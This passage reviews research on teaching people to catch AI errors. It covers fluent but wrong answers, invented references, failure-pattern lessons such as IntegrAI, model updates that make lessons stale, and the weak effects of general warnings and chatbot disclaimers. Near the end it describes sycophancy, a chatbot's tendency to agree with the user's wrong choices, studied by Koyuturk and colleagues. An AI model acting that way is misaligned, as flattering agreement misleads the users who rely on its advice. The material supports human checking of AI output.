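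Fluency doesn't help reviewers spot errors either, because both right and wrong answers can be fluent. In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, three academics scored the chatbots' answers and tended to reward length and the number of references, regardless of the references' quality. Asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist, Gemini answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. Oliveira and colleagues considered this answer speculative, but none of the three academics objected, although they had been asked to report errors. They may have felt that the correction at the start made the rest acceptable, and three people are too few to generalise from. A lesson could teach reviewers to ignore polish, but that would remove a misleading cue without giving them a reliable one, and might just make them more suspicious.

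Reviewers need calibrated trust, which means accepting sound work as well as rejecting faulty work. Komissarov lists this need as a difference from inoculation, though it separates reviewing from McGuire's experiments much more than from the game *Bad News*. The game's results are more worrying, because players mostly became more willing to call headlines false.

But suspicion may do less harm in reviewing than in those experiments, where people could express it only by giving a headline a lower rating. A suspicious reviewer can look up a reference, find that it is real and accept it, losing only a few minutes. This argument doesn't hold when there is no quick check, as with omissions, or when reviewers are too busy to make one.

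Finally, AI errors may change faster than manipulation techniques, and a lesson on types of error is useful only while those types last. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". Published papers do not yet show a decline. Korea JoongAng Daily reports a second Columbia study, of science and engineering papers, which found false references in one paper in 435 in early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023. However, papers often take months to appear, so these figures are weak evidence about the newest models. Trainers would need to keep their examples current. Opening sources would still be useful even if every cited source were real, because a real source may not support the claim.

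### Do people agree on which type an error belongs to?

If each type of error is meant to prompt its own check, reviewers have to be able to tell the types apart. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested something close to this with twelve models' answers to maths problems in eleven languages. It focused on one failure, in which a model identifies a necessary detail but later drops or misuses it, such as working out a discount and then leaving it out of the final price.

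A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, first sorted the failures into types. It found evidence of more than one type in 50.1 per cent of them, so their label depended on which type the procedure tested for first. Depending on the order, the dropped-detail type made up from 26 to 76 per cent of all failures. A claim that one kind of error is the most common can therefore depend on how the researchers handled cases that fitted several kinds.

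Beesetty then asked native speakers of each language to judge a sample of answers. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The speakers' judgments matched the model's almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (0.93), but only slightly more often than chance on whether a wrong answer involved a dropped detail (0.09).

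People could still apply the type fairly consistently. A second set of native speakers judged the same wrong answers and gave the same verdict as the first set on 83.5 per cent of items (an agreement score of 0.66). When Beesetty gave the model the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second set rose to 0.64. Most of the disagreement between the model and the people had come from differences in their instructions.

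These people had no training as judges beyond a short definition and one example, which is about what a reviewer would take away from a 15-minute lesson. But their task was easier than a reviewer's because they knew the correct answer and had to decide about only one type of error, while a reviewer doesn't know whether anything is wrong and would have several types in mind. The kappa of 0.66 also leaves out 21 items that someone in the second set marked "Unclear", and counting those as dropped details lowers it to 0.47. In Oliveira and colleagues' study, the academics used many criteria at once and regularly confused them, for instance by treating a short answer as an incorrect one.

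Some of the judges' disagreements came from faults in the problems rather than from the models. The Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems left out the fact that one man's puppies had spots. Without that detail, 11 per cent of the puppies were spotted, but the answer key still gave 89. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed most of the answers to dropped details, though many had correctly solved the problem as written. A reviewer who checks AI work against a faulty source can make the same mistake.

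Overlap between error types may matter less for training than these figures suggest. Nearly all the cases that fitted more than one type involved the same two, a dropped detail and reasoning that starts well but goes wrong later. A reviewer would find either by following the reasoning step by step, so the name they give it makes little difference. Confusing an invented source with an omission would matter more, because looking up the references will not reveal what a summary has left out. Trainers could avoid much of the problem by grouping errors by the check that exposes them, regardless of their cause inside the model.

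## Can people be taught where a particular model goes wrong?

Many reviewers regularly check the work of one AI system. A trainer could teach them which tasks that system often gets wrong, such as multiplying fractions, instead of general kinds of error. Researchers call a described group of such tasks a failure pattern. A reviewer can recognise a fraction problem before knowing whether the answer is right, so it matters less that the error leaves no visible sign. Experiments with such lessons have had mixed results, and an update to the model can make a lesson wrong.

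### How researchers turn errors into lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built software called IntegrAI that prepares such lessons almost automatically. The method has five steps:

1. Collect the model's errors. The researchers give the model tasks with known answers and record which ones it gets wrong. They also record how people do on the task, alone and with the model's help, because a lesson is only useful where people rely on the model too much or too little.
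2. Group them. Software converts each task into a list of numbers, so that similar tasks end up close together, and then looks for clusters where people should change their habits. Each cluster has to be large enough to matter, and most of the tasks in it have to call for the same advice.
3. Describe each group in words. A language model sees examples from inside and outside the group and writes down what sets the group apart. The software then finds examples that don't fit the description, and the language model revises it. For one group of road photographs, the first description was of a highway at night. Two revisions later it also said that the road was clear of traffic, which was what distinguished the group.
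4. Turn each description into advice, which is either to use the model's answer on such tasks or to ignore it.
5. Teach people and test them. A learner tries one example from the group and finds out whether they and the model were right. The learner then reads the description and the advice, and looks through more examples. Afterwards the researchers compare people who had the lessons with people who did not.

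In an earlier version of the method, learners had to write the descriptions themselves. Only half got the groups right, and they did significantly better on the task than the rest.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the lessons on people who had to say whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. Each condition had 50 participants, who each judged 20 photographs. The image model and unaided people both got roughly 79 per cent right. People who used the model got 77.2 per cent right without the lessons and 82.6 per cent with them, a difference of about one photograph in 20 (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons).

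The researchers think the content of the lessons caused the improvement, because a simpler course built on another method's groups produced no significant gain. But people who took the simpler course scored 80.4 per cent, and with standard errors of about 1.3 points on each course's score, the experiment can't show that either course was better.

The second test used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. This time the lessons had no effect. People got 74.4 per cent right with them and 75.0 per cent without. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was far better at the questions than the participants, who got only 52.8 per cent right alone. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer and often wrote there that it could not answer, which warned people even if they had no lessons. Everyone,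 including the comparison group, had also seen a summary of the model's strengths and weaknesses before starting.

Other participants had no lessons but saw the advice on screen whenever a question fell into one of the groups. They scored 69.8 per cent and took about six seconds longer per question. The drop was not significant after correction (p = 0.10), but the result gives employers no reason to expect pop-up advice can replace training.

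### Which groups are worth teaching?

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the lessons failed with GPT-3.5. The model's errors might have been too scattered to form groups worth teaching, or the groups might have existed but the software failed to find or describe them. People might also have learned something, but the researchers measured the wrong thing.

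To check for groups worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues use two measures:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A trainer could teach either of these groups:

| Group | Answers | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
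| Narrow | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1 |
| Broad | 500 | 70 | 430 | 70% | 0.16 |

A reviewer who checks every answer in the narrow group finds errors in half of them. In the broad group, the reviewer finds errors in one in seven, which is not much better than the one in ten expected from checking at random. The broad lesson helps the reviewer find more errors in total, but only because the reviewer checks half of all the answers.

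General failure types may have the same problem as the broad group. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model to sort about 7,000 failures, drawn from 83 models and 35 datasets, into 17 types. The most common were faulty logic and leaving out something the task required. These types describe the error rather than the task, so a reviewer can't tell which answers have faulty logic until they have found the fault. They can pick out answers that involve reasoning, but that group is huge and mostly correct. This is less of a problem for invented sources, because a reviewer can check each reference quickly.

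Some errors also can't be grouped. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes bias, a tendency to give a particular wrong answer, from variance, inconsistency between attempts. Suppose a model gets 30 per cent of fraction problems wrong. If it always fails on those with mixed numbers, a more precise description can isolate those problems. If instead it fails on any given problem three times in ten, no description can isolate a group with a higher error rate.

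For GPT-3.5, at least, some groups of questions were worth teaching people about. Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by existing labels, such as exam subject, and called a group teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one in three questions wrong. In MMLU, all five mathematics subjects qualified, as did two health subjects, which together accounted for 36.7 per cent of the health errors. In MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled by the skill they require, five groups qualified and accounted for 37.6 per cent of the errors.

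People may have fewer lessons to learn than there are groups. Every mathematics subject in MMLU qualified, so a trainer could replace five lessons with a single one about not trusting GPT-3.5 with maths.

### Can software find the patterns?

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the groups they already knew about. In the simplest method, they gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, all the questions the tested model had got wrong and asked what these had in common. With D5, they also gave GPT-4o questions the tested model had got right. Two other methods, IntegrAI and mapper graphs, first grouped similar questions and then had GPT-4o describe each group.

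Another language model scored how well the best description matched each known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its scores were close to those of a human judge on the descriptions they both rated. These are the average scores, with the number of known groups in brackets:

| Method | GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1) | GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS (5) | GPT-3.5, MMLU maths (5) | GPT-3.5, MMLU health (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
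| Asking directly | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper graphs | No result | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

According to Stringham and colleagues, a description that scores 4 is usually detailed enough to teach from, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. IntegrAI's description for questions on abstract algebra, "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", scored 3. It is too vague to help a reviewer decide what to check. IntegrAI's average score was 3.25 or lower in every test, so poor descriptions may well have contributed to the failure of the original lessons.

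Even the better scores may overstate how well the methods work. They measure whether a method found the known groups, but not how many false patterns it also produced, which a reviewer would have to learn too. Stringham and colleagues also told IntegrAI and D5 how many groups to look for, which a trainer wouldn't know. GPT-4o had only one known group, yet no method scored above 3 on it from the wrong answers alone. Asking directly scored 3.67 when it was also given the model's reasoning.

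### Predicting when the model will fail

To test the last explanation, Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam-question experiment with a different measure. Participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain, but they no longer answered the questions themselves. They judged 20 questions, studied the descriptions that IntegrAI had produced for the original experiment, and then judged the same 20 questions again in a new order.

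The 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried paid online workers, but many of them misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons for their choices.

After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants did better (p = 0.0009, d = 0.88). The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for those with one. The effect is large, but the study had no control group, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions twice.

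The scoring is a bigger problem. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions and marked "uncertain" as the correct answer. Before the lesson, participants had no descriptions to compare the questions with, and their accuracy on these five was zero. Afterwards it was 63 per cent. If these questions count towards the overall score, they raise it by about 16 points, which could be most of the reported gain. To that extent, people had learned when to answer "uncertain" rather than where GPT-3.5 fails.

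Results for individual subjects varied a great deal. The table shows how often participants were right about whether to use the model, for eight of the 14 subjects:

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Marketing | 50% | 67% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
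| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Stringham and colleagues report that participants improved on ten subjects and got worse on four, though one of the ten is the set of questions that matched no description. The descriptions mentioned nearly all the subjects where participants improved and none of those where they got worse. On the four that got worse, people seem to have applied a description that didn't fit. For example, participants were told in one description that GPT-3.5 does well on questions related to sociology, and they apparently took this to include moral scenarios. They expected the model to fail on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and only three times after it.

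A prebunking game relies on players applying its lesson to material the lesson didn't cover. Here, when people did that, they often got worse at predicting errors.

Stringham and colleagues conclude that whether lessons on where a model goes wrong seem to work can depend on the measure used. However, they didn't measure how accurately people and the model answered together. Mozannar and colleagues did, and found no improvement, but they tested different people, so the measure may not be the only reason the results differ.

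The two measures could still disagree, because knowing that an answer is doubtful only helps someone who has a better way to get the right one. At an error ratio of 0.5, the model is right two times out of three. If participants did no better on those questions than on average, they would be right only about half the time, and would lose marks by following the advice to ignore the model.

Reviewers can often look something up or ask an expert, so predicting a model's failures is closer to their job than answering exam questions is. But the participants judged questions without having to find a mistake in an answer, and saying you wouldn't use a model is different from rejecting its work. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as something people do, rather than something they think or feel. By that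 definition, the experiment did not test whether the lesson reduces over-reliance.

### How long do such lessons stay true?

Even a perfectly remembered lesson can mislead a reviewer if the model has changed. On MathCAMPS, at the same threshold, GPT-3.5 had five teachable groups and GPT-4o had only one. That one group covered only 11.2 per cent of GPT-4o's errors, so a reviewer who learned the pattern would have no guidance on the rest, though Stringham and colleagues see an advantage in having just one pattern to learn.

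Both models are now several generations old, and more accurate models give trainers fewer errors to work with. Suppose a model makes ten errors in 1,000 answers. A group that includes half of those errors can contain at most 15 answers if its error ratio is to reach 0.5. The trainer could accept a lower ratio, but then reviewers would spend more of their time checking correct answers. Someone would also have to mark 10,000 answers to collect 100 errors and look for patterns in them.

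Out-of-date lessons can do harm, as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed with a game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and neither earned nor lost money if they worked out the answer themselves. Players who accepted all the advice would break even, so to earn money they had to learn where the AI failed, for instance on blue squares.

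Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85 per cent for some players. Those whose improved AI made no new errors earned more than players whose AI had not improved, but those whose improved AI made new kinds of errors earned less, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

Recent models also lose some abilities when developers update them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of several models on grading how well a passage answers a search query, using the same instructions each time. The models included four versions of Google's Gemini Flash released between May and September 2026. From version 3.7 to 3.8, 2.3 per cent of judgements went from right to wrong, compared with 28.0 per cent between two older models, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini.

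Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the earlier version's correct judgements, but they are consistent with the paper's accuracy figures only if they are shares of all judgements. GPT-4o Mini was right in about 58 per cent of cases, so GPT-5 Mini was wrong in nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly.

These figures don't show how quickly lessons go out of date, because a new version can fail on different questions within the same group while the lesson about that group remains true. The small loss between the last two Gemini versions suggests that some lessons could still hold after a minor update, at least on this one task.

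A lesson may also depend on the instructions the model receives. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded passages directly, giving too much weight to one detail caused 31.3 per cent of the lost judgements. When it followed a detailed marking scheme, this caused only 1.1 per cent, and the most common fault was dismissing slightly relevant passages. These diagnoses came from the model itself, though the researchers checked 50 of them. If the diagnoses are right, a team that rewrites its prompts may need new lessons even if it keeps the same model.

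Reviewers would benefit from software that could warn them which answers an update is likely to have made worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for such a warning sign in small, freely available models. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple maths, while comparing the two versions' outputs helped more often on harder maths and programming.

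Reviewers could instead rely on their own sense of which tasks are hard, but the evidence for this is mixed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that the maths and programming problems a model finds difficult differ systematically from those people find difficult. In *SciPredict* (2026), where models predicted the results of scientific experiments, human ratings of difficulty tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. Intuition may therefore be a fair guide in some fields but misleading in others.

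A trainer who has kept the original tasks and their correct answers can run the tasks on each new version of the model and recalculate the error ratio for every group taught. This would show which lessons no longer hold. To find new weaknesses, the trainer would also have to look for patterns in the new version's errors. The trainer would then have to persuade reviewers to give up advice that used to be right.

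## Do general lessons and warnings about AI failures help people catch errors?

A general lesson about how AI fails would be useful to reviewers who use several models, and trainers wouldn't have to rewrite it after every update. Researchers have tested a few such lessons, along with one-line warnings that AI makes mistakes. In several of these studies, people either behaved as before or accepted less AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. However, a short warning helped in a task where people could easily see the right answer for themselves, and a two-hour workshop with practice changed how pupils dealt with a chatbot.

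### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. A control group of 17 read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction, then a lesson on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to write a clear request.

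The lesson covered several general types of failure, including invented facts and references, mistakes in maths and logic, and social bias. Screenshots showed real examples, such as ChatGPT describing an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. The lesson also warned that ChatGPT sounds just as confident when it is wrong. It advised students to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the whole text.

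The students then worked through eight logic puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, they decided whether to use ChatGPT's solution, and if they rejected it, they chose from four other answers.

| | With the lesson | Without the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |

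The lesson nearly doubled under-reliance, and this difference was significant (p = 0.025). The fall in over-reliance was not.

The paper's title is too definite, because 36 students are too few to show that the lesson had no effect on over-reliance. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent range for the change in over-reliance from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. A fall of 27 points would cut over-reliance roughly in half. The estimated rise in under-reliance is also imprecise, with a range of about 2 to 33 points. Puppart and Aru call for larger experiments but doubt that these would find a large effect.

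They do not report d′, the measure of discrimination, but it can be roughly calculated from their group averages. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.37 with the lesson and 0.73 without it. The same calculation puts the cut-off for rejecting advice at about 0.15 with the lesson and 0.51 without it. This suggests that the lesson made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right advice from wrong, which is also what critics say about *Bad News*. The drop in d′ is only about one standard error, so it is not good evidence that the lesson made students' judgement worse. But even though half of the advice in the test was wrong, which should favour suspicious people, trained students made the right decision only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent in the control group.

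Many students seem to have rejected wrong advice without finding the mistake. Students across both groups rejected it 69 times and chose the correct answer in 22 of those cases, or 32 per cent. Guessing among the four options would have given 25 per cent. Of the 36 students, 19 accepted a solution in which one object weighed minus 200 grams.

The lesson's content may explain part of this result. It taught students that ChatGPT can fail at even simple maths and logic, and all eight puzzles were of that sort. Students therefore had a reason to doubt every solution but no reason to doubt one more than another. Two of the lesson's three tips also couldn't help in the test. Students saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT again, and looking up facts doesn't solve a logic puzzle.

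The test may also have made suspicion look more harmful than it would be at work. Once students had rejected ChatGPT's answer, they could no longer choose it, even if they then worked out the puzzle and found that ChatGPT had been right. At work, a reviewer who doubts a reference can look it up and still accept it.

On the other hand, Puppart and Aru excluded five students who read the lesson in less than 30 seconds. This is reasonable in a study of what the text teaches, but an employer's results would include people who skim.

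Trained students reported learning more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about the limitations. If so, telling people that AI makes mistakes may add little, and the hard part is applying that knowledge to a particular answer.

Short texts may still work in other settings. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with simulated AI systems in which a text reduced over-reliance. One text warned that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data. The other, a five-minute lesson, also reduced under-reliance.

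### Telling people to be sceptical

Trainers could also skip the explanation and ask people to question the AI's advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025) tried this in *Interacting with fallible AI*, with 131 people in four experiments. Some participants sorted pictures into real photographs and AI-generated images, and others sorted geometric shapes into two types. They first did this alone and later with advice that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from an AI system. About 90 per cent of the advice was right at first, but this fell in steps to 45 per cent before returning to 90.

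Everyone heard that the AI performed well but could make errors. One group was also told that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The extra message made almost no difference. The group that heard it followed 44.2 per cent of the wrong advice and 85.1 per cent of the right advice, compared with 46.0 and 85.9 per cent in the other group. The calculation used for the Estonian students gives a d′ of about 1.2 for both groups.

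Peters and Scharlau also compared each person's performance with and without advice. The sceptical group benefited slightly less from correct advice and was not reliably protected against wrong advice.

People noticed when the advice got worse. In the paper's results, trust fell during the bad phase, although the abstract reports that it rose. According to a summary by TRR 318, the research centre in Paderborn behind the study, trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved. But people performed no better after the bad phase than before it, and having less trust in the AI did not help them recognise which advice was wrong.

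A similar warning worked better in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026). Participants imagined they were doctors and classified tissue samples as diseased or healthy by checking whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours, for example 60 per cent dark cells and 40 per cent light.

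In their second experiment, half of the 198 participants read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased or make wrong recommendations. On the samples where the AI was wrong, people who had read the warning made errors about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the rest. On samples with the opposite mix of colours, where the AI was right, both groups made errors about 6 per cent of the time. The warning therefore reduced over-reliance without an obvious drawback. After the researchers switched off the AI, people who had read the warning made about half as many errors as the others on the samples the AI had got wrong, which suggests that they had picked up less of its bias.

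The other two experiments show some limits to the effect. In the first, 175 students were split into three groups. Those told that 20 per cent of the AI's advice was wrong made errors on 13 per cent of the samples where the AI was wrong. The rate was 20 per cent for those told that 80 per cent of the advice was right, and 29 per cent for those told nothing about its accuracy. Vicente and Matute conclude that it helps to stress the risk of error, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant. The third experiment repeated the general warning and added a group that worked without AI. The warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

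The warning may have worked better here than in Peters and Scharlau's study because the task was easier. Anyone who looks closely can see whether a sample has more dark cells than light ones. Peters and Scharlau's participants had an average d′ of 0.95 when they worked alone, which corresponds to about 68 per cent correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. If they doubted the advice, they often had no better answer of their own.

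If so, a general warning would help reviewers more with errors they can check quickly, such as invented references, than with omissions. However, the two studies differed in many other ways, and neither varied how hard the advice was to check.

### Disclaimers on chatbots

Many people have seen a one-line general warning on a chatbot's page. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested such a disclaimer with 400 participants. Each participant answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

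Some participants saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice. Others saw advice with the model's low-confidence words highlighted, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. A control group saw ordinary advice.

These measures reduced over-reliance, but people generally made less use of good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, meaning that people more often followed the better answer, whether the model's or their own, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. This fits the idea that a warning helps only when people have a way to check the answer, since they can reread an argument but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. Participants' confidence also tended to rise more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, so a reviewer's confidence may be a poor sign that they checked well.

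Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed this and other research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (June 2026). They focused on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital, but found few direct studies of these and drew mostly on studies of related tasks. They conclude that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures they reviewed. The review gives no average effect because they did not pool the results statistically.

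Two of the trials they describe are particularly relevant to reviewers. Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the notice did not change how the students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues tested an inoculation that warned people about AI as a source of information. It lowered people's general trust in AI, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation still influenced them as much as before.

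Blanchard and colleagues separate a warning's possible effects on whether people doubt an answer, check it, and rely on it. People can also check an answer and still miss the error. All 18 studies in the review's main table looked at reliance, but only six looked at checking and two at doubt, so when a warning fails, researchers usually can't tell which step went wrong. Trainers need to know, because people who never doubt an answer need a reminder, while people who look for an error and miss it need more knowledge or a better way to check.

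The review found more promise in measures that make checking easier or point out specific risks. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a particular model tends to fail also helped people verify its work.

Courts keep finding invented citations in legal filings, which fits the view that awareness isn't enough. Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by mid-May 2026. But we can't tell from a list of failures how many errors lawyers caught because of a warning.

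TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) drew on the review to advise companies to keep records of chatbots' answers and have a person check important ones before anyone acts on them. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain how that person will find the errors.

### Practice in questioning a chatbot

A lesson can also teach people what to do when they have doubts. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on using chatbots. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then discussed as a class the common problems in AI answers. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt (the instructions a user types) would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and, if necessary, revised the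 prompt or asked a further question.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out important details the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
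| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop group did significantly better than the other pupils with poor prompts, while the small difference for good prompts was not significant. So there was no clear sign that trained pupils had simply become more suspicious. Their average d′, which measures how well they told good prompts from poor ones, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, but it was not significantly higher (p = 0.15).

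The increase in follow-up questions is the strongest result. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly helped pupils act on their doubts. This fits with another result, that unnecessary doubt did less harm to trained pupils. When untrained pupils replaced a good prompt, their final answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they kept it, while trained pupils scored no lower.

Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The trained pupils' judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been good (p = 0.012), which Clerc and colleagues interpret as more accurate judgement. However, they did not collect the chats, to protect privacy, so they could not check whether an answer a pupil had accepted was right. The result is indirect evidence that the training helped pupils spot errors, because the researchers knew only that the poor prompts tended to produce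 poor answers.

Trained pupils' final answers were slightly better, with an average of 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3 (p = 0.040).

The workshop may not have caused all these differences. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not individual pupils at random, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Trained pupils had to be present on two days to be counted and the others on only one, which may have left the trained group with pupils who attended school more reliably. The control group had no activity in place of the workshop, so some of the effect could come from the trained pupils' two extra hours with a chatbot.

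Even if the workshop caused all the improvement, judging a prompt is a different task from finding an error. Pupils could compare the prompt with the problem on their sheet and see what was missing before the chatbot wrote anything, whereas a reviewer usually starts with the finished text. Learning to ask follow-up questions would be most useful to reviewers who can question the AI system themselves.

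Koyuturk and colleagues also tried to change how people question a chatbot, using a lesson about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with the user. All 60 participants watched a short video that introduced the problem. One group then watched a video with five general tips on writing prompts. The other group's second video explained sycophancy more fully and gave five ways to reduce it, including leaving their own opinions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

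After the sycophancy lesson, the odds that GPT-4o placed the user's wrong choices at the same positions in its own ranking were about three quarters lower than in the other group. But the model repeated just as many of the user's wrong choices overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement in the AI's advice, yet it reports no effect of the lesson on how closely that advice matched experts' rankings.

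The group that had the sycophancy lesson also started with closer agreement between the users' order and the model's, so part of the later drop may have been a return to normal. Because everyone had seen the video about sycophancy, we can't tell from the experiment whether knowing about the problem helps. The experiment also measured errors in the AI's advice, but not whether people noticed them.

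### Knowing when to use AI at all

A general lesson might also help people decide which questions to ask AI. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. The participants were 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education.

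Ayre and colleagues asked people to rate how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health problems on a five-point scale. For higher-risk problems, the average rating was 2.42 among people who had seen the animation and 2.69 among those who had seen the images, compared with 3.12 among people who had seen neither. The lessons made no difference for lower-risk problems.

This effect is more selective than that of the Estonian text, which made students more suspicious of right answers as well as wrong ones. A similar lesson might help reviewers decide which documents need the closest checking. But people who say they would not ask ChatGPT about a serious symptom may still do so when they have one. The trial also gave participants no AI answers to judge, so it does not show whether they could spot a mistake in one.

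### Which lessons did better, and for how long?

The table compares the studies that tested a lesson or warning. Where it gives two percentages, the first is for people who had the lesson.

| Study | Lesson and length | Practice or reading | Outcome | Delay | Effect on wrong output | Effect on right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works and fails, about 4 minutes | Reading | Using advice on puzzles | None | 48.7% against 55.9% accepted (not significant) | 36.8% against 19.1% rejected |
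| Peters and Scharlau | Instruction to be sceptical, a few sentences | Reading | Following advice on images | None | 44.2% against 46.0% accepted | 14.9% against 14.1% rejected |
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | General warning, two sentences | Reading | Errors in classifying samples | None | About 17% against 30% errors | About 6% errors in both groups |
| Bo and colleagues | Disclaimer shown with the advice | Reading | Changing an answer after advice | None | Better overall decisions on LSAT questions only | Included in the same measure |
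| Clerc and colleagues | How chatbots work and how to question them, 2 hours | Practice | Handling prompts and answers | Two days | Poor prompts: 51.5% against 66.7% accepted | Good prompts: 74.4% against 79.2% accepted (not significant) |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Sycophancy and how to reduce it, short videos | Watching | Errors repeated by the AI | None reported | Fewer errors copied at the same rank, but no fewer overall | Not measured |
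| Ayre and colleagues | When to ask ChatGPT about health, short animation or images | Watching | Intention to ask | None reported | Not measured | Not measured |

Results were more encouraging in studies where people could easily check the advice, had practised what to do next, or had learned which kinds of question were riskier. Telling people that AI can be wrong did little to help those who had no good way to check whether the advice in front of them was wrong.

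It is hard to say which of these features matters most. The French workshop was much longer than the Estonian text and included practice, but its pupils were also younger, did a different task and weren't randomly assigned. To find out what practice adds, researchers would have to compare lessons with and without practice, keeping the content and length the same.

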